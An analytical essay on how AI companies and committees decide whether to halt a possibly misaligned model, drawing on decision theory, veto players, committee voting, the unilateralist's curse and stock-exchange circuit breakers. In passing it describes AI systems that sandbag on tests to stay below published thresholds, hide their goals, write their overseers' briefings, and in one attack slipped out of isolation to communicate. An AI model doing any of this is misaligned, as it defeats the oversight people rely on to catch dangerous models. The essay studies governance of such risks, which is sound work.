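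As things stand, nobody is likely to find out whether the alarm over the shelved model was false. An unreleased model can't cause incidents among customers, and we would learn little about it from a better-behaved successor. OpenAI could find out more by keeping the model and testing it again in a year or two, when the tests are better. If developers did this with every model they held back, they would gradually learn how often their alarms are false, which is the figure they most need for setting a threshold. It wouldn't cost much. It might be embarrassing, though, and an outside evaluator would probably have to review the results before anyone believed them.

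### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training from November to January, though no alarm had prompted the delay. The company wanted better protection against theft of its next model, and better alignment, before it started.

Halting can make sense even without an alarm. In the worked example, one model in ten is dangerous, so a decider whose threshold for halting is below a 10% risk halts before running any test. She then needs evidence that the risk is below her threshold before she can continue. Amodei set a similar condition, saying that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

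Amodei said Anthropic would lose time by pausing. Six weeks is "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The actual loss is somewhat smaller, since Amodei admitted that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Investors weren't alarmed, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock the same day.

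Anthropic has made decisions that required bigger sacrifices. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model for four months, and Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that this gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was.

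Anthropic's delay of the first Claude is the closest case here to a recognisable false alarm, because people have since used similar chatbots for years without a catastrophe. The delay may still have been right, given what Anthropic knew at the time. A developer that halts at a 31% risk should expect more than two-thirds of its halts to be false alarms.

Nobody will be able to make even this rough judgement about the six-week delay, because the model it concerns doesn't exist yet. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during the delay. That suggests the security work was worth doing, but we don't know how many of the issues were serious, and we can't tell from them whether the next model would have been misaligned.

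Outsiders can't check the delay itself either. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed the run by more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. In that filing, Anthropic said the delay was to protect the model from theft. Alignment appeared as a reason only in the November essay.

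Some critics think six weeks is far too short. Eli Lifland, one of the people behind AI 2027, doesn't expect anyone to work out how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Much of this disagreement is about how quickly the evidence can improve. If six weeks of work could show whether the next model is safe, a six-week delay would be worthwhile. If it would take ten years, Anthropic will have to decide in January knowing hardly more than it did in November.

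In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say how confident Anthropic would have to be that it was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice in time. The promise also depends on what "we" believe, and some of the company's thousands of people may already have come to believe differently.

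## Does an institution decide like a single person?

When Dario Amodei says that "we would stop", he describes Anthropic as if it were one person who could change her mind and act on it. The formula for the decision threshold also assumes one decider, who weighs a false alarm against a miss. But a company has executives, committees and a board, which may all have different thresholds.

Political scientists have argued about this simplification since *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explained the American decision to blockade Cuba in three different ways. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy discussed them for a week with a group of advisers known as ExCom, then ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union eventually removed the missiles. Graham Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence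 of Decision*, in 1971.

### Three explanations of the blockade

Allison thought that most analysts treated a government as a single rational actor that has consistent goals, lists its options, works out the consequences of each, and picks the one that serves its goals best. To explain an action, the analyst looks for a goal that would make it sensible. ExCom considered six options: doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. The blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. It left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether his ships would turn back. If he refused, the United States could escalate in steps close to home, where its forces were much stronger.

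In Allison's organisational model, a government is a loose collection of organisations that follow their own procedures. Its leaders can choose only actions that these organisations already know how to carry out. The best simple forecast is that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it did yesterday.

This model explains some details that the rational one doesn't. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a quick air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, so its estimates of sorties and casualties bewildered ExCom. Its manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, and its commander wouldn't promise to destroy more than 90% of them. Moving a missile actually took six days, but nobody established this until the second week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

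In Allison's political model, a government's action results from bargaining between officials with different jobs, loyalties and ambitions, and may be something none of them wanted at the start. Allison's slogan for the way jobs shape opinions is "where you stand depends on where you sit". He attributes the blockade to a coalition of the three advisers President Kennedy trusted most: Robert McNamara, the defence secretary; Robert Kennedy, the President's brother; and Theodore Sorensen, the President's aide. McNamara feared a nuclear war, and Robert Kennedy thought a surprise air strike would make his brother another Tojo, after the Japanese prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. The supporters of the strike included military chiefs whom the President found much less congenial.

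### What survives the criticism

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972) argues that Allison underrated the President. A president chooses most of the people who bargain with him, decides who gets into the room, and can dismiss them. Robert Kennedy was attorney general, which gave him no claim to a say about missiles. McNamara ran the defence department but was among the least warlike of the advisers, so his position did not follow from his office. On 27 October, after an American plane was lost, ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site in Cuba, and President Kennedy overruled it.

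Krasner also thought Kennedy made the most important decision at the beginning, when he ruled out both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy. A different president might have accepted the missiles, which Kennedy knew didn't greatly change the balance of power. Krasner worried that Allison's approach lets leaders blame bad policies on the bureaucracy.

Evidence that came out later supports Krasner on this point. Kennedy secretly recorded the ExCom meetings, and the recordings show he was much more willing than most of his advisers to trade American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba. His brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, and most of ExCom didn't know. Allison, writing in 1969 without this evidence, described the trade as an option the Americans had rejected.

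Allison also suspected that the Navy had disobeyed an order to move the blockade closer to Cuba, though he called such accounts "somewhat speculative". Dan Caldwell, a political scientist who examined Navy records in the 1970s, concluded that it had obeyed. But the organisational model explains another part of the blockade better. The Navy was following its usual procedures when it forced Soviet submarines to the surface. Nobody in Washington knew that those submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, a fact that emerged only decades later. Krasner himself found Allison more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them.

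Bendor and Hammond's *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) gives the fullest criticism of the models' logic. It argues that the rational model did worse in the comparison because Allison made it too simple. His rational government faces little uncertainty, and the model ignores how an opponent might respond.

They illustrate what he left out with a small game in which the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can send missiles or not. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets should hold back. If the Soviets hold back, the Americans have no need to inspect closely. But if the Americans inspect casually, the Soviets should send the missiles, which gives the Americans a reason to inspect closely again. Each side therefore does best by being unpredictable. An observer might blame this erratic behaviour on a muddled bureaucracy, although both governments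 were rational. A company testing a model that hides its goals could be in much the same position.

Bendor and Hammond think the political model has the opposite fault. It includes so many variables, down to officials' personalities and debts to friends, that it's hard to say what it rules out. It also largely ignores hierarchy. A president can sack his subordinates, but they say he might still have to bargain with those who have powerful allies outside the government or know things he doesn't. They add that people who share a goal can still disagree about the facts, and will then usually argue about evidence instead of trading favours. A better test might settle the dispute on AI 2027's committee if all its members want to avoid a takeover, but it wouldn't help much if half of them mainly want to protect the company.

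In 1999 Allison published a revised edition of the book with Philip Zelikow. Bernstein concluded in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still didn't explain the crisis or resolve some of the original's conceptual problems.

I think a leader who is paying close attention can decide much as one person would. Bendor and Hammond cite a study which found that bargaining among officials mattered mostly when the president and his closest aides were not attending to an issue or didn't know what they wanted. But I think organisations still affect what reaches even an attentive leader before she decides, and what happens to her order afterwards.

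### One memo and three predictions

Suppose researchers at a leading AI developer send their managers a memo estimating a 15% chance that the company's newest model, which already does much of its research, is misaligned. A rival is three months behind.

If the company decides like a rational person, its response depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 10% it halts, but it would have carried on if the chance given in the memo had been 5%. Replacing the executives with others who had the same goals and information would make no difference.

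The organisational model predicts that the memo will go to whichever team handles the most similar problem. If that is the security team, its staff will check whether the AI model has broken into anything, find that it hasn't, and close the case. If it is the team that approves releases, the memo will wait for the next release meeting, although the AI model is already in use inside the company. A memo with a figure of 40% would get much the same treatment as one with 5%. If the chief executive does order a halt, the staff will carry out the kind they have practised, which might mean cutting off customers while the research agents keep running, because another team looks after those.

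Bendor and Hammond view routines more favourably than Allison does. They ask how well America could have run a blockade without any procedures to rely on. Similarly, a company that has rehearsed stopping its research agents has given its leaders another useful option.

The political model predicts a compromise. The head of research needs the AI for the next training run, the head of sales has promised it to customers, and the head of safety wants it switched off. They agree on two weeks of extra tests while the AI continues at half its usual scale. Nobody proposed this at the start, and it might neither preserve the company's lead nor contain the AI. The chief executive's offer in AI 2027 is a similar compromise. The result might be different again if the head of safety were away.

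| Model | What settles the company's response | Likely response to the memo | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rational actor | The chance of danger, compared with the company's threshold | Halt if the threshold is below 15% | Stronger or weaker evidence, or a closer rival |
| Organisations with procedures | Which team receives the memo, and what it normally does | Routine checks while the model stays in use | A different or better-rehearsed procedure |
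| Officials who bargain | Who takes part, and who has the chief executive's trust | A compromise such as extra tests at reduced scale | Different people, or a change in their influence |

The predictions differ enough that a company's records could be evidence against some of them. If a developer responded to weak and strong warnings in the same way, its behaviour would be hard to explain with the rational model. OpenAI's response on 27 June 2026 looks like an organisational process, since on-call staff handled an alert as an operational matter and, as far as we know, nobody senior weighed the danger against the drawbacks of stopping. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like one person's, although we know little about who argued for what.

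A scenario writer therefore needs different information for each model. A single threshold is enough for a company that behaves like a rational person. The organisational model requires knowing the company's procedures, and the political model requires knowing who takes part in the decision. The political model requires the most information and is the easiest to fit to any result afterwards, so it's a poor place to start if either of the others will do.

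### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. The company was a big business "still controlled by a nonprofit board" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). Neither investors nor staff had a formal right to overrule the directors.

Four of the six directors had agreed on the dismissal. They were Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, who also lost his board seat and then resigned from the company. The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples.

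Investors began pressing for his return over the weekend. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered on Monday to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after he had helped dismiss Altman. Many employees had also expected to sell shares in a deal, now in doubt, that valued the company at about $86 billion.

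Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

The new board oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said the firm had found that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the old board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. According to the summary, the firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

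This was not a halt, and the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous model, so the case is very weak evidence of how a board would weigh signs of misalignment. But we can learn something from it about what can happen when an oversight body uses its strongest power against a popular chief executive.

Trust and safety may also be harder to separate than the review's finding suggests. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by pointing to the review. If Toner is right, the directors couldn't rely on the reports they needed to judge whether a model was safe, which would have undermined their oversight even if they weren't worried about any particular model.

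A simple rational model would have wrongly predicted that Friday that Altman would stay dismissed, because the board had the legal power to dismiss him and had decided to use it. Bendor and Hammond's more demanding version would have the board anticipate how others would respond. Directors who did that might have noticed that the staff could leave together, that Microsoft could afford to hire them all, and that a company without staff wasn't worth controlling. The review found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, also reports its finding that they had acted without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns.

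The organisational model explains some of the board's clumsiness. The board had no practice at dismissing a chief executive, and it appointed two interim replacements in three days. But the model doesn't explain why Altman came back.

The political model explains that best. Altman returned as chief executive but not, at first, as a director. One of the people who had dismissed him stayed on the board, and the agreement included an investigation of what had happened. Probably nobody would have proposed this bargain on the Friday he was dismissed.

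Bendor and Hammond's objection strengthens this explanation because they specify when a superior has to bargain. Altman was formally the board's subordinate, but Microsoft, the other investors and almost the whole staff backed him. The directors had no comparable support, and perhaps less information about the company than he did. A chief executive without those allies would probably have stayed dismissed, whatever the personalities involved. A scenario writer may only need to record who could make the company unworkable if they disagreed with the board.

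We can't tell whether the employees would have reacted the same way if the board had dismissed Altman for ignoring evidence of misalignment. They had heard almost nothing about the board's reasons. If the board could have shown them a model's written plan to deceive its developers, it might have kept many of them on its side, although they would still have had shares to sell.

### What tabletop exercises can test

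Nobody can rerun the events of November 2023 with different directors, but organisers can repeat a tabletop exercise with new players as often as they like. If changing the players hardly changes the outcome, the outcome probably depends on their positions and the rules.

Three series of exercises simulate AI crises. In those behind AI 2027, players act as people such as company leaders and government officials, and somebody plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, teams play rival governments and companies. In the "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, an American research institute, players act as senior American officials advising the president.

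RAND's design is the best suited to studying deliberation. Everyone is on the same side and receives the same news, so organisers can present one crisis to several groups and compare their advice. It is less useful for studying a race, because no rival team is trying to get ahead. The other two designs include rivals, but a game with many teams can go in so many directions that it's hard to say why two runs ended differently.

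Intelligence Rising's facilitators recall that the companies usually raced each other, whoever was playing them. The AI Futures Project's accounts of its own exercises are also mostly anecdotal. The organisers don't seem to have run any of the three as a controlled experiment, keeping the powers fixed while changing the players, or the other way round.

Such an experiment would need many games. Suppose that companies halt a dangerous model in 20% of ordinary games, and in 50% of games where the head of safety can veto its use. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this very large effect by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need nearly 40 games of each kind, or almost 80 in all. Intelligence Rising took four years to reach 43. Short exercises with a single team would make the experiment much more practical.

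More games wouldn't solve every problem. Players miss moves that a superhuman AI might find, and they know that nobody will lose a job, a fortune or a friend because of their decisions. When they must decide within the hour, there is also no time for weeks of bureaucratic delay, so most of the procedures in Allison's organisational model disappear.

The designers also decide who can act, as Krasner said presidents do. A sensible designer writing a game about OpenAI in early November 2023 would have given the board the power to dismiss the chief executive, and might well have treated the staff as background. The game would then have ended on the Friday, with Altman gone. Players might have discovered the threat of mass resignation if the rules had let them invent moves, but only if somebody was playing the staff.

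Games have sometimes anticipated events well. In April and September 1964 the American military ran two games about Vietnam, Sigma I and Sigma II. In both, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give in, and the United States was drawn further into the war. McGeorge Bundy, the adviser who had told Kennedy about the missiles in Cuba, played in the second game. Five months later he recommended a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam.

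## Does the number of people who can say no change the outcome?

Giving a company's head of safety a veto can make halts more likely, depending on what she can veto. If nobody may switch a model on without her signature, she can keep it off by herself. If the model is already running and every senior manager must agree before anyone changes how the company uses it, she can block other people's changes but can't halt the model by herself.

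In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis compares governments by their veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before a course of action can change. In the United States, the President, the House and the Senate are veto players over new laws, and in much of Western Europe each party in a governing coalition is one. Tsebelis argues that the status quo is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their aims are further apart, and when each one's members are more united.

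The definition also covers people with no formal veto. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft were in effect veto players in November 2023, because the board couldn't make Altman's dismissal last without their agreement.

### How far three managers can move

Imagine a company runs its newest model at full scale. The head of research would prefer 80% of that scale, the chief executive 50% and the head of safety zero. All three must agree to any change, and each will accept one that leaves the scale no further from their preferred figure. The head of research will go down to 60%, which is as far from 80% as 100% is, and the other two would accept that. So the company can choose anything from 60% to 100%, but it can't halt the model. Tsebelis calls this range of possible changes the winset of the status quo.

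Taking away the chief executive's veto would make no difference, because she accepts everything that the head of research accepts. Tsebelis calls this absorption and warns that just counting veto players can therefore mislead. Giving a veto to a head of sales who wanted 95% would matter much more, because the scale then couldn't fall below 90%.

Whoever makes the proposal also has some power. Among the original three, the head of safety would propose 60% and the head of research 80%. With the head of sales included, neither could get below 90%, so it would matter less who made the proposal. In AI 2027, the chief executive proposes the compromise to a divided committee.

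A compromise can also be hard to undo. Once the company has settled on 60%, the head of safety will veto any increase and the head of research any reduction. The scale will stay there until new evidence changes what one of them wants, or someone else takes one of their jobs.

### What happens when nobody agrees

If the same three managers have the same vetoes but the model starts switched off, the head of safety already has what she wants. She therefore refuses every proposal, and the model stays off.

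Tsebelis makes the same point about government budgets. He argues that having several veto players preserves whatever a country is used to, so Italy keeps its high deficits and Switzerland its low ones. Many economists had argued instead that governments with several veto players run large deficits, because each one demands a share of the money.

In an earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), Tsebelis says that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". For most laws the two are the same, since last year's law stays in force if nobody can agree on a new one. They differ for an AI system that is doing research. If AI 2027's committee can't agree, Agent-4 keeps making a year of progress every week instead of staying as it was in October. A halt would preserve the status quo in the ordinary sense, but the rules protect carrying on because that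 is what happens without a decision.

The same number of vetoes can restrain a developer or protect it from restraint, depending on whether they apply to releasing a model or to halting one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, which keeps the model off the market. But when a model is already in internal use, each additional person who must agree to a halt can prevent it.

A company can change what happens by default without changing who holds a veto. OpenAI did this in August, when it told staff to pause after a serious alert unless they could show that the alert was false. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every AI agent an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it. Under either rule, the system stops if the people deciding can't agree.

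Tsebelis studied legislation on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies and found that countries with few veto players passed more of the important laws. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but mostly minor ones. A developer that needs wide agreement to change a running model might similarly make many small fixes without halting it, though labour law is a distant comparison.

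He also expects judges and officials to become more independent when politicians can't agree to overrule them. If so, an AI system that runs a company's research might also become more independent when its managers can't agree on how to correct it.

### Three reviewers

Tsebelis's veto players disagree because they want different things, but people who want the same thing can also disagree, because each may misjudge the evidence. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) examines how the effect of such mistakes depends on an organisation's structure. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each reviewer in turn approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

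Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each approves a dangerous model 30% of the time. If all three must approve, the model passes 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If one approval is enough, it passes about 66% of the time, because it is blocked only when all three reject it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%).

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
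| All three | 2.7% | 73% |
| Two of three | 22% | 97% |
| One of three | 66% | 99.9% |

The same reviewers might instead have to decide whether to halt a model that is already running. Each would vote to halt a dangerous one 70% of the time. If a halt needs all three votes, it happens 34% of the time, so the dangerous model keeps running 66% of the time, the same figure as in the bottom row of the table. Sah and Stiglitz point out that, in general, requiring everyone to agree to stop is equivalent to letting any one person approve.

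If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring three approvals instead of two stops 19 more dangerous models in every thousand reviewed, but also 219 more safe ones. The stricter rule is worth having if approving a dangerous model is more than about 12 times as bad as blocking a safe one. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals. A company that added a fourth reviewer but still required only three approvals would let through 8.4% of dangerous models, about three times as many as with three reviewers.

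If all three reviewers read the same flawed test report, 30% of dangerous models could pass instead of 2.7%.

Reviewers may also be less strict when they know that somebody else will check. Sah and Stiglitz find that each reviewer in a two-level hierarchy should be less strict than one whose approval is final. Some leniency is sensible because a lenient first reviewer rejects fewer good projects. But if each of the three reviewers became lenient enough to approve 67% of dangerous models, about 30% would pass all three, and the company would be no safer than with one careful reviewer.

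When something goes wrong after three approvals, it is also unclear who is to blame. This is one reason Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on named owners, since a decision can otherwise disappear into the "diffused responsibility" of a committee. They don't mean that one person should take the blame for a whole institution's failure. Their proposal is compatible with several vetoes if each reviewer signs separately and writes down a reason. It is harder to apply when carrying on is the default, because a dangerous run can then continue without anyone approving it, and every manager can truthfully say that they wanted a change and the others blocked it.

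### Ten votes

AI 2027's committee needs six votes out of ten to slow down. If each member independently has a chance p of voting that way, the chance of exactly six such votes is

210 × p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴

where 210 is the number of ways to choose six members out of ten. Adding the chances of seven, eight, nine and ten votes gives the second column of this table.

| Each member's chance of voting to slow down | Committee slows down if that needs six votes | Committee slows down unless six vote to continue | Six votes needed, but all members get the same briefing |
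|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 37% | 42% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% | 49% |
| 60% | 63% | 83% | 52% |

The third column shows what happens if Agent-4 stops unless six members vote to keep it running. The two rules give different results only when the vote is tied at 5–5, which happens a quarter of the time when each member is equally likely to vote either way. Reversing the default has almost the same effect as making every member ten percentage points more likely to vote to slow down, and it is probably much easier than persuading ten people.

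The second and third columns assume that members vote independently, which rarely happens on real committees. Votes on the American Supreme Court, for example, are positively correlated. Members of an AI company's oversight body would read the same memo, hear the same presentation and talk to each other.

Suppose the briefing is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. Each member has a 70% chance of voting to slow down after an alarming briefing and a 10% chance after a reassuring one, so the average is still 40%. But the committee slows down 85% of the time after an alarming briefing and almost never after a reassuring one, or 42% of the time overall. The last column uses the same 60-point gap in every row.

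With a shared briefing, the three committees hardly differ. A member's general attitude matters much less than it did, and the tone of the briefing determines most votes. In the extreme case, where all ten members always vote the same way, the committee halts exactly as often as a single member would. A scenario writer who wants to know how such a committee will vote should therefore ask who writes its briefings before asking who sits on it. In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 helps write the briefings by November.

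### When any developer can go ahead

Several people within a company may have to approve a model, but companies usually don't need each other's approval, so each can go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this leads to too many harmful projects even if everybody means well. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits became a major pest.

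In Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model of the unilateralist's curse, each agent estimates the value of a project, makes a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project's harm is about the size of a typical error, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. The average estimate of a large group tends to be accurate, but the most optimistic member decides, and that member's estimate tends to be further too high as the group grows.

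Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. AI developers also want revenue and a lead over their rivals, which makes them more likely to go ahead. But they read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap. This lowers the chance that at least one of them goes ahead by mistake, and if they always made the same mistakes, four developers would be no more dangerous than one.

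They propose that agents in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests. Each agent could demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, and in one version of the model the required estimate nearly doubles when the number of agents rises from two to four. The agents could also agree to follow a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the next February could agree on safety guidelines.

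A vote among the companies that can build the most advanced AI would be biased toward building it, because people who think a project is too dangerous tend not to acquire the means to carry it out. The vote would leave out many of the people who decided that nobody should build it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this bias in general terms. National laws don't solve the problem, because the country most optimistic about the project is the most likely to allow it.

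Their principle would discourage a company from building a dangerous system alone, but it would also discourage an employee from leaking a warning memo alone, as someone does at OpenBrain. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. They concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, a point that an online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that an imaginary vote on Ellsberg's leak could include people without access to the papers. The historical objection is also weaker for AI takeover than for most projects, because people could still respond after past mistakes, even the rabbits.

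When anyone can block a project, the curse works in reverse and too many good projects fail, as may happen when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If ten of the reviewers from the earlier example all had to approve a model, they would let through almost no dangerous models, but they would also reject 65% of safe ones. A company in that position would be under great pressure to get around its reviewers.

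### One careful developer among several

Sah and Stiglitz describe a market economy as a mixture of hierarchy and polyarchy. Each large firm is something like a hierarchy, but the firms together form a polyarchy, where one firm may accept a project that another rejects. This limits what vetoes at a single AI developer can achieve.

If four developers each have a dangerous model and one reviewer who approves such models 30% of the time, the chance that at least one model goes ahead is 76%. If one developer requires three independent approvals instead, the chance falls only to 67%. If all four do, it falls to 10%.

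On these figures, a company that pauses alone makes the world slightly safer, but most of the benefit comes when the others follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues are therefore nearly right that such a company could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. They point out that rivals have sometimes agreed to check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

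A developer that halts alone can still help its rivals judge their own models. In Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, a firm normally can't tell whether another firm has already rejected the project it is considering. If firms label the projects they reject, other firms can apply a stricter test to those projects. An AI developer could do the same by telling its competitors which training method produced the model it halted.

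The four developers in the example are also equally advanced, which makes a single veto look weaker than it sometimes is. If only the leading developer can build a dangerous system, a veto there prevents anyone from building one until another developer catches up. For OpenBrain, that would take about two months. But the immediate danger in October 2027 comes from OpenBrain's own Agent-4, and a halt at OpenBrain would deal with it whatever DeepCent did next, as long as Agent-4 could still be switched off.

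## Rules fixed in advance or judgment at the time

Even if a company has three careful reviewers check every model, all three may give way when a rival is about to overtake the company. One remedy is a pre-committed trigger, a written rule that if a test gives a certain result, the company will stop until it has taken certain precautions. The alternative is to trust the people in charge to judge each case when it comes up.

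Economists have argued about this choice for half a century, and since 2023 several AI developers have tried triggers on themselves.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain. The government announces that it won't pay for flood defences. If people believed this, nobody would build and the defences would never be needed. But people expect that once there is a town on the plain, the government will protect it because that will be the sensible thing to do, so they build.

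Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan today includes a promise that won't be worth keeping when the time comes. The government in the example would do better if it couldn't change its mind, even though it is neither foolish nor dishonest.

Suppose an AI company promises to pause if its models become dangerous. It expects the promise to be worth $8 billion, because regulators will hold off and cautious researchers will want to work there. There is an even chance that the models will become dangerous, and pausing would then leave the company $4 billion worse off than continuing. The promise is worth making, since it brings in $8 billion at an expected cost of $2 billion. But if the models do become dangerous, the company will already have the $8 billion, and pausing will only lose it $4 billion. Regulators and researchers who foresee this won't trust the promise, so the company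 won't get the $8 billion.

Keeping the promise can also become more expensive over time. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them multi-year. These commitments will make a long pause much harder for the company than it would have been in 2023.

A company may abandon a promise because it has learned that the danger is smaller than it feared, but it will give outsiders that explanation whether or not it is true.

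A trigger also means that nobody has to win an argument during the crisis. In AI 2027, the safety team has to persuade OpenBrain's leaders to shelve Agent-4, and fails. Had OpenBrain already promised to suspend any model whose internal activity showed unexplained signs of deception, the team would only have had to show that the probes had found such signs. The leaders could have broken the promise, but they would have had to admit it. A regulator could also check whether a score passed a published threshold and training continued, which is easier than judging whether a company took a warning seriously.

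### Stock-exchange circuit breakers

Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall too far. "The stop was written when everyone was calm," they say, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

American exchanges adopted these circuit breakers after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23% in a day. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next morning. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, without anyone having to decide whether investors' fear of the pandemic was justified.

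The rule took years to get right. The first version, in 1988, stopped trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was about 12% at the time. The exchanges later raised the threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much by October 1997 that a fall of only 4.5% was enough to stop trading. The exchanges then switched to percentages. In May 2010 shares fell about 9% in a few minutes and mostly recovered without reaching the new 10% threshold, so regulators and exchanges lowered it to 7%.

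China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on the first day and again on the fourth, after about 15 minutes of trading. Many people blamed the rule, because investors rushed to sell before it stopped trading as prices neared a threshold. An AI company approaching its own threshold might similarly hurry to finish a training run before the next test.

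Exchanges also have advantages that AI companies lack. Prices are public, so nobody argues about whether the market has fallen 7%. Most halts last only minutes. And every trader stops at the same moment, so nobody loses ground to a rival.

### What a trigger can miss

A trigger is also a judgment, made by people who knew less than those who later apply it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for what a model can do in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research. But the attack on Hugging Face began when agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the attack didn't involve Astra, the model that OpenAI thought might be crossing its highest threshold for hacking.

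OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and its own staff's use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work, but the attack came from a test. OpenAI then stopped much of its research. It seems to have done so on its own judgment, since no published threshold had required it.

Companies can game triggers as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. A developer could similarly test a model without the tools that bring out its full abilities, or release a series of updates that each seem too minor to need testing. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent both, but somebody still has to decide which updates are minor.

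The model itself might game the tests by deliberately doing badly on them, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. If the threshold were published, such a model could aim to score below it. The framework's remedies include assuming that the model can do better than it scored, but deciding how much better again requires judgment.

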